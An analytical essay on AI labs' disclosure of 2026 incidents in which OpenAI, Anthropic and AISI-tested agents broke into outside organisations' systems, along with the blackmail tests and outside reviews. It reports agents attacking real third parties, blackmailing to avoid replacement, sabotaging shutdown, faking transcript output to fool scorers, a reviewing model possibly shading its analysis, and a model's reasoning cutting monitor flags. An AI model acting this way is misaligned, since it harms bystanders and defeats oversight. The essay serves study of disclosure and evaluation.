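Grossman's reasoning applies to details as well as to whole incidents, so readers of a partial account should assume the worst about what it leaves out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that within three days of the first post, industry executives were asking for more details, including an explanation of how the model had justified its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged reporters' questions, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date.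 A suspicious reader would have been right, because the missing facts included warnings that staff had seen in May and June. But suspicion alone did not get those facts out quickly, and they took another month to emerge.

The theory explains Anthropic's disclosure less easily. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the lab in the example would gain from disclosing only if outsiders still valued it at about 86 or more afterwards, so Anthropic would have had to expect a very mild reaction.

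But exposure was probably more likely than the victims' ignorance suggests. Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, knew about the incidents. A public registry had automatically removed the malicious package Claude posted there, and a security company's scanner had run the package. Once Anthropic decided to warn the victims, three more organisations would know. A lab that feels obliged to warn its victims therefore has much less chance of keeping an incident secret.

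OpenAI's disclosure also gave outsiders a reason to suspect that other labs had had similar breaches, which moves a silent lab down the table from 92 towards 80. It made ignorance a weaker excuse too. On this view, Hugging Face's candour contributed to OpenAI's, which in turn contributed to Anthropic's.

None of this proves that Anthropic made such a calculation. The company may have published because it thought that was right, and anyone can make the theory fit afterwards by assuming the company placed a high enough value on candour. The theory most firmly predicts that a lab will stay silent when its victims know nothing and its rivals have announced nothing, but no one can count the labs that do so.

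### Breaking the bad news first

The step from 60 to 70 in the example depends on people rewarding candour. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether they do, and found that a person or organisation fares better when it breaks its own bad news than when someone else does. They call this *stealing thunder*.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments. In the main one, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some students learned of the donation from an oversight committee and others from the politician. Other groups read a confession in which he also explained why he had come forward, how his team had found the problem, or both.

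Across the six experiments, those explanations made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. A lab's candour may likewise help its reputation for honesty but not for competence. Anthropic's July post included one such explanation, of how staff had found the break-ins.

The students' answers also show how easily people miss who confessed. On a nine-point scale, they rated the statement that the politician had publicly admitted his conduct at 6.00 after an ordinary confession and 4.28 after the committee's announcement. Although the students had just read the text, the version they read had only a moderate effect on this answer (r = .33). These ratings measure whether readers took in the message, not how much trust the politician gained. But someone who sees only a headline about a rogue AI is probably even less sure that the lab reported it.

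A company's existing reputation and the type of crisis matter too. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) describes an experiment with 273 Dutch participants that varied who broke the news, whether the organisation had a good reputation, and whether the crisis involved a harmful product or immoral conduct. Among organisations that confessed, those with a good reputation kept more trust and more willing customers. Confessing first worked better than waiting when the crisis involved a harmful product. The Hugging Face breach had elements of both kinds of crisis, because the containment was defective and staff had let a worrying run continue.

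The result least favourable to AI labs is in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), by Sang Yeal Lee, which found that stealing thunder (disclosing a crisis before others do) worked less well when participants were explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. It worked better on people who were attached to the brand. Lee found no effect on how severe people thought the crisis was, so a lab that discloses a breach first should not expect the public to find it any less alarming.

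None of these experiments involved an AI lab, and most tested reactions to a single invented event. They cannot show what happens when a company discloses its third or fourth incident in a few months. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the tactic may not be equally effective everywhere.

### The backlash of May 2025

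Anthropic had already learned that candour could bring hostile publicity. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that included the staged blackmail test. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) recounts headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". In another test, the model alerted the authorities when it judged that someone was using it unethically. Critics on social media attacked this "ratting behavior", and some people said the results would make users distrust both the model and the company.

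Some of this criticism was for the behaviour itself, since a customer might reasonably object to a model that reports its users to the police, whoever makes that public. But the blackmail took place in a scenario designed to force the model to choose between being shut down and manipulating someone. Anthropic took the blame for behaviour its own testers had set out to find, while labs that had not published such tests avoided blame.

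Goldman worried that other labs would respond by saying less. Some safety researchers argue more broadly that fear of bad press and the wish to keep a commercial edge lead labs to keep safety research private. There were signs of secrecy at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model's release, and one governance expert called it "meager". The Financial Times had reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some generative AI papers for six months.

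All of these events happened in March or April 2025, before the backlash, so it cannot have caused them. Competition and the rush to release products are likelier explanations. In May, OpenAI launched a public web page for its safety test results, a step towards openness. The deterrent effect could still be real, however, because this evidence would not show a lab's decision against running or publishing an embarrassing test.

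Anthropic kept publishing despite the backlash. Its 319-page system card for Fable 5, released in June 2026, disclosed deep in the document that the model would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Researchers found the passage and protested. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model on a Tuesday and had agreed by Wednesday to tell users whenever this happened. The company also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

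This disclosure hurt Anthropic too, but here the critics were objecting to a choice the company had made. Their objections had some effect, as users can now see when the restriction applies. Without the passage in the system card, the critics might not have known there was anything to object to. The card's length gave Anthropic little protection, since the people who read system cards closely are often those who object in public.

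### Lawsuits, rivals and regulators

Legal risk can push a company towards silence or disclosure. Researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog say that lawsuits follow the disclosure of a cyber-attack almost automatically, and they think this is probably the real reason firms keep quiet. Yet the firms that disclosed attacks were more likely than the silent ones to be in high-technology industries, where the risk of litigation is high. Their explanation is that a firm likely to face lawsuits also has more to lose if it hides an attack.

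Labs may word some disclosures carefully because a victim's lawyers could use what they write. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had built the test environment. That wording commits Anthropic to making the fixes without quite accepting sole blame.

Disclosure can also earn goodwill from the people best placed to complain. OpenAI developed its account in contact with Hugging Face, the company it had hacked, and gave it access to OpenAI's models for defensive work. The first post ended with Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying he was "grateful for the collaboration". He would probably have been less generous if Hugging Face had traced the attack to OpenAI by itself.

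One lab's disclosure can also hurt other labs. Two days after OpenAI's post, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for curbs on the technology, which would affect every developer. How much other labs suffer depends on what outsiders think went wrong. Rivals may gain customers if outsiders blame a faulty server at one company, but all the labs look worse if outsiders conclude that capable agents tend to attack systems outside their tests.

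The second lab to disclose can try to influence that judgement. Anthropic described its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's aims. It also pointed out that Claude had an open internet connection, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a vulnerability. These differences are real, and they also favour Anthropic. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

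The effects on recruitment and on relations with government are harder to measure. Openness should help a lab hire safety researchers who want to publish, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. A reputation for caution does not reliably protect a lab from conflict with government. In early 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to give it full access to Claude, objecting to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about incident disclosure, but it shows that other disagreements can outweigh any goodwill a lab earns by being open.

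### The charge of marketing by fear

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses AI labs of publishing alarming studies as marketing, timed to coincide with product launches. The accusation is plausible because describing what makes a model dangerous also shows what it can do. A security team that reads about a model breaking into a well-defended company may be frightened but also want to buy the model.

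Labs often publicise a model's risks close to a product launch or other business event. Anthropic published the blackmail finding when it released Claude Opus 4. In April 2026 it revealed its Mythos model but held it back from the public, partly because the model was so good at getting past cyber defences. In June the company released a model of the same class and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

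Some of the wording would also suit a business that wanted to seem powerful. In its first post about Hugging Face, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. It left out the earlier warnings that made it look careless, which would fit the same motive, although haste could explain the omission.

Analysts made the same complaint about Anthropic's July post. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research wrote that it was hard not to see the announcement as marketing as well as a security incident. Anthropic had said that its newest model stopped by itself, which Constellation took as a hint to customers to upgrade. But customers could not yet have bought that model, because it was an internal research model.

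Timing is weak evidence for Sacks's charge, since labs publish a system card when they release a model, whether their motive is safety or sales. The July disclosures are a better test because the labs published them in response to a break-in rather than alongside a product. Anthropic's post was not a strong advertisement for Claude as a hacking tool. Anthropic wrote that Claude had got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex vulnerabilities. In one run, Claude tried and failed to raise money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.

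Organisations with no model to sell have found similar behaviour. In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even after testers told it to allow the shutdown. This is evidence that labs are not simply inventing alarming results. They may still word and time their disclosures to serve their own interests, and a lab can be sincerely worried about a finding while its marketing staff see it as useful publicity.

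The accusation may harm a lab even if it is false. If Lee's result also holds for AI, readers who take a disclosure for a sales pitch will give the lab less credit for its honesty. In the worked example, losing all of that credit lowers the value of a disclosing lab from 70 back to 60, and disclosure is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 52 per cent.

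## How the description of test conditions changes the conclusion

A lab that discloses misbehaviour still chooses how much to say about the test in which it happened. Readers need to know what the testers told the model, which safeguards they had turned off, whether they built the scenario to provoke the misbehaviour, how many runs they made, what else the model could have done, and whether it seemed to know it was being tested. Leaving out any of these can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

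### What readers need to know about a test

Readers need to know a model's instructions to judge whether it broke a rule. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Claude was told that it had no internet access but was given no limits on where it could look. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems it was allowed to target. Similarly, AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. According to Cyber Daily, AISI wrote afterwards that it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Readers who don't know this may think the models defied orders. But testers who stress the missing instructions can make the conduct seem too excusable, since inventing people to deceive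 a stranger is wrong even if nobody has forbidden it.

"Safeguards off" can describe different test conditions. In the Hugging Face test, OpenAI switched off its filters and also used models with "reduced cyber refusals", which were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anthropic removed the filters and monitoring but kept each model's ordinary safety training, so the break-ins by its models are stronger evidence that this training failed. Readers will overestimate the danger to customers if they never hear that safeguards were missing, but may underestimate it if that is all they hear. UK AISI wrote that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Mythos 5, which is available only to invited organisations, ships without the classifiers built into Fable 5.

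Anthropic also wrote in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins. It tested this and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped all three. But a separate monitor, which checks records of a model's work afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the targets as simulated. When staff removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

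Misbehaviour is easier to explain if the model had no legitimate way to finish. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit the exercise, but a fault in the set-up stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside organisation's machine. Anthropic later gave the internal research model behind one of the July incidents a working way to quit without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone. A report that omits such conditions exaggerates how readily a model attacks, although models can face impossible tasks in ordinary work too.

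One run can also be falsely reassuring. In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its internal research model had stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. Anthropic had warned at the time that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but it still listed the model's restraint as one way they differed from OpenAI's.

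A model that suspects it is being tested may attack something it would otherwise leave alone, because it thinks the target is fake, or behave better than usual, because it thinks the testers are checking its conduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, encountered both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios for AISI. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2 per cent of runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked far less, so the researchers could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

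### The blackmail test of May 2025

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one scenario. Claude, acting as a fictional company's assistant, learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The testers also instructed Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The 84 per cent figure comes from a version in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. Blackmail was more common when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

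Claude behaved differently when it had options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement, strongly preferring legitimate ones such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

In 84 per cent of test runs, Claude chose blackmail over replacement after its testers had given it a secret, a deadline and a reason to think about its own future. Headlines saying that the model had "resorted to blackmail" left out both the instruction about goals and the lack of alternatives. Someone who saw only the headline and the number could take 84 per cent for the chance that Claude would blackmail a user who annoyed it.

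The coverage also made blackmail look peculiar to Claude. A month later, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

In another version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This makes the result harder to dismiss as play-acting. The comparison does not prove that the conclusion caused the behaviour, because Claude's own conclusions determined which group each run was in.

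Later models do much better in these tests. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that blackmail had almost disappeared. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked much more often than earlier models that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, some misbehaviour returned. Part of the improvement was probably real, but a score of zero is weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside tests if the model recognises that it is being tested.

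### The dispute over contrived scenarios

The best-known criticism of this research is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, several of whom worked at AISI. They compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers thought a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until a review of the recordings showed that many of his signs followed prompts from his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. They object to the reliance on anecdotes, the lack of control conditions, weak theory and a habit of describing models in terms of human desires and beliefs.

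Some of these objections apply to the blackmail test. The researchers wrote the motive, the secret and the lack of other options into the story, much as Nim's trainers supplied the cues. A language model trained on a great deal of fiction may continue the story in the obvious way.

Lynch and colleagues conceded that their scenarios were artificial and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They replied that they were trying to find failures before models had enough autonomy to cause harm. They also varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately, which answered part of the complaint about controls.

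The 2026 breaches gave testers a better reply to critics of contrived tests, who mostly worry that such tests exaggerate danger. Nobody had written a script to tempt the models, but faulty set-ups accidentally produced similar conditions: tasks with no permitted solution and a way to reach the internet. Anthropic's staged tests had also missed the problem, and so understated the danger. Before releasing Mythos 5, the company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits.

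The critics are still right that these tests don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of such an exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. However, the automated tester that plays the model's surroundings tries to draw out misbehaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise outside the test. Such a figure is useful for comparing models that have faced the same scenario, but not for predicting what a customer will normally see.

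### How OpenAI and Anthropic described their breaches

In July 2026, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and the result as an "unprecedented cyber incident". Nine days later, Anthropic called its own cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

OpenAI's version focuses on the models. "Hyperfocused" suggests too much of a good quality, and "unprecedented" implies that the company could hardly have prepared. "Unprecedented" is accurate about the outcome, which according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* was the first publicly documented case of a leading lab's own models breaching another company's systems. But it was less novel inside OpenAI, given the trouble in May and June. "Hyperfocused" is harder to defend, because METR and Redwood later identified the motive as passing off answers as honest, which is an attempt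 to deceive the testers. By August, OpenAI wrote more plainly that its models had "circumvented controls" during "routine testing".

Anthropic's wording puts more blame on the company but protects the model, which is what Anthropic sells. It is partly accurate, since Claude had been given false information about its internet connection. But the same post contained evidence against this reading. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, before deciding it was in a simulation.

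In September, Anthropic largely withdrew the claim. It wrote that it should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the break-ins to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the task, as well as to the open connection. The July post had described Claude getting into one company's database, and the September account added that Claude had deleted a user's account.

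The September post also describes a product decision, distinct from any harness failure or unexpected model behaviour, that bears more directly on responsibility than either company's July wording. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks because staff found it much more usable and there was some weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic's tests at the time showed that the released version behaved only slightly worse. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

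Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He thought the labs and AISI shared one failure, which was that nobody was monitoring the tests. That failure makes the testers responsible whatever the models were doing, but AISI's later experiments show that it doesn't excuse the models.

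### AISI's replay of its own breach

In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 attacked a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model concluded that it was on the real GitHub and that "the consequences are genuine", but it still treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, its main failing was a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented the attack.

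Järviniemi and colleagues tested this idea. During a long task, the software running a model periodically replaces the full record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced words such as "persona" that wrongly suggested a simulation. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They also stopped the model at the same point and asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

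With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but the attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

For Mythos 5, this badly weakens the defence that the model thought it was in a simulation. If that belief had driven the attack, changing the model's answers about the maintainer should have changed its actions too. The reasons it gave for thinking he was fake were also poor. It often cited a file in his project written for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants, and sometimes cited the year being 2026. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of invalid reason, all in favour of a simulation.

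Anthropic found the same bias in its own Mythos 5 incident. Separate copies of the model, shown each result from that run in isolation, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

One weakness of the replay is that it was itself a simulation, so a model that called the maintainer fake was right this time, and the models may have picked up signs of that. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for this reason. Another is that Mythos 5 started each run with an attack already under way, which may matter a great deal. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into its own incident, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent if three turns had passed. In the same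 incident, a single blunt line stating that a host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading its package by the original route. This seems to contradict AISI's result, but the line came immediately before the model's next step, while AISI's clarifications were in a long summary.

The defence applies differently to Anthropic's other models. The internal research model stopped every time researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, so a false belief helps to explain what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company's site in about 69 per cent of replays, and adding proof that the business was genuine made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, most of which was harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator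 cut it to zero.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The conditions mattered, but they cannot fully explain the attacks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the AISI run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of attempts, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

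Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI's models raised the possibility of a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's real internal work, so the remark alone does not show that a model has understood its situation. Their study also answers some of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* by changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect. It is less careful about mental language, since its central term is "motivated reasoning", although the researchers admit that the motive is hard to establish.

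### Which runs to count

In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs. In September, it added a seventh run to the original six, from records that search had missed. It also reported a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The rate fell because the wider search included many records in which Claude had little or no opportunity to attack anyone, not because Claude had become safer.

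The incident that did the most damage gives the opposite figure. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. This doesn't establish a failure rate of 100 per cent, because a run was counted only if Claude broke in. If it had noticed the real company in another run and left it alone, there would have been no incident to report. The sample is also very small. A model that stopped half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of carrying on in all four runs, if the runs were independent.

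Most readers want to know how often a model attacks when it is stuck on a task and finds a real system within reach. Answering that requires a count of every such run, including those that ended harmlessly.

AISI's July tests come closer, because the agents had internet access by design. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that this is "a count, not a rate". Most of the actions came from one agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, gives a rate for Mythos 5, with nine of 43 runs affected, or 21 per cent. That is thousands of times higher than one in 23,500, but it covers a single model on tasks that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable.

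The results for Mythos 5 alone run from zero to 100 per cent, depending on the test and on what the testers counted.

| Test of Claude Mythos 5 | What the testers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack | Attacking the simulated company | 0% |
| AISI's original test, on the real internet | Any unsanctioned action | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated coding tasks | Trying to get out of the sandbox | 59% |
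| AISI's 100 simulated hacking scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise | At least one severely harmful action | 82% |
| AISI's replay with 16 clarifications | Continuing or preparing the attack | 100% |

Comparing models within one test avoids some of this trouble. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried, but their written reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical reasons, such as expecting the attack to fail, which might not have stopped a more capable model.

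## Outside reviewers and staff as a check on a lab's account

Most of the figures about the 2026 breaches come from the company that built the model or from the tester whose containment failed. A lab's report on itself is weak evidence even when everyone involved is honest. The lab holds the logs, decides which ones anyone searches, and faces the consequences if the findings are bad. It also chooses the scope, so an accurate report on one incident can leave out several others.

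An honest lab can also miss incidents. Anthropic used an AI agent for its first search of old hacking tests, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Anthropic staff noticed these in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth break-in among them.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack, and they agreed on terms on July 29. Two people from METR and one from Redwood went to OpenAI's offices for a planned two days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

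OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13. The reviewers could answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had requested about whether the hacking test itself had contributed. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The reviewers therefore could not examine the message board from May or the June 27 decision to let a suspicious run continue, although the decision fell within the review period.

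A day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that this included running the models involved and analysing their training data. The reviewers at OpenAI could do neither, because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, and the terms did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

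OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR kept the right to describe the terms and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and it stated that OpenAI had not. The noted redactions include some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others.

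Even on these terms, the reviewers added a good deal to OpenAI's first account, describing the agents' motive and a long effort to falsify records. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained output faked this way. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But METR could not rule out subtler fakes, which could mislead anyone who investigates an incident by reading transcripts.

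Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so the reviewers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol's analysis often favoured the agents it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR wrote that it could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis.

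OpenAI became more forthcoming as the work went on. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers, in their drafts, pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The count of agents is therefore fairly reliable, but the account of why they attacked is less so because it depends more on Sol's reading.

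In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the online forum LessWrong, some readers objected to the word "independent". One wrote that no other industry would use it for a review that the company could redact and whose reviewers needed the company's goodwill to be invited back. This reader wanted labs to give investigators the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the reviewers return for more data when the first batch was inadequate.

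METR's reviewers wrote in footnotes that they knew a report like this might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. This supports part of the objection, though the reviewers stand by their conclusions. Any effect was probably more on emphasis and tone, which OpenAI's feedback also covered, than on the numbers.

### CrowdStrike and the victim's logs

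The introduction to OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike's job as validating "key findings" and helping to identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. It does not specify which findings CrowdStrike validated, what records it saw or whether it could disagree in public, so readers learn little more than that a competent firm was involved.

METR and Redwood did not vouch for OpenAI's report either. They had not seen its text beforehand, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37 pages and the reviewers' 91 came out on the same day, which could make them look like parts of one inquiry.

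Hugging Face was probably the most independent check on OpenAI. It had its own logs, did not need OpenAI's permission to publish them, and had good reason to report the damage in full. METR could compare the two companies' records on at least one point. The transcripts agree with Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on July 13. Nobody could make such a comparison for Anthropic's July disclosure, because the victims Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing.

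### Anthropic's incidents and the British test

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the reviewers much more freedom than OpenAI's did. It initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The investigation covers all four break-ins from Anthropic's own tests.

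Anthropic withdrew most of its July claim of an operational failure before METR reported, explaining that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. An outside review in July would have been a useful check on that claim, but might have delayed the warning to the victims.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated the breach during AISI's tests. AISI had left the internet connection open and accidentally set unsolvable tasks, so it would look better if the model were to blame, while Anthropic, which had trained the model, would look better if the test were at fault. Yet in the replays in both of their October reports, Mythos 5 usually continued the attack. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which suggests it was not trying to shift the blame to AISI.

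AISI's and Anthropic's counts are also consistent. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as saying that it ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic counted nine such runs for Mythos 5, which leaves one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the only other model that AISI named. The two organisations probably worked from the same transcripts, so the agreement helps confirm their counting but doesn't verify the transcripts.

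AISI's main contribution was to make the event public. In August, two months before Anthropic's detailed assessment, the government tester disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked strangers. AISI also checked its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time of its first report, according to iTnews.

### Conclusions without the evidence

A lab that lets reviewers see its secrets usually keeps the right to redact their report. The terms used to be tighter. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on its freely downloadable model gpt-oss in 2025, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. METR (2025) wrote that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to differences between a published paper and an earlier draft. Since then, METR has negotiated the right to put a redaction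 statement at the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important was missing except where the text noted it.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This is a safety question because dangerous abilities could arrive with little warning if progress speeds up sharply. METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews with key staff, and saw results for unreleased models and data on training and computing power. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

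Anthropic did not change METR's conclusions. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's statement that it was free to publish its overall views on risk. In METR's view, Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

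Some support for the estimate is public. Anthropic's index of test scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. It also notes that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, a correction no outsider could have made.

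METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This was METR's second criticism of Anthropic's risk reports in a year. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions.

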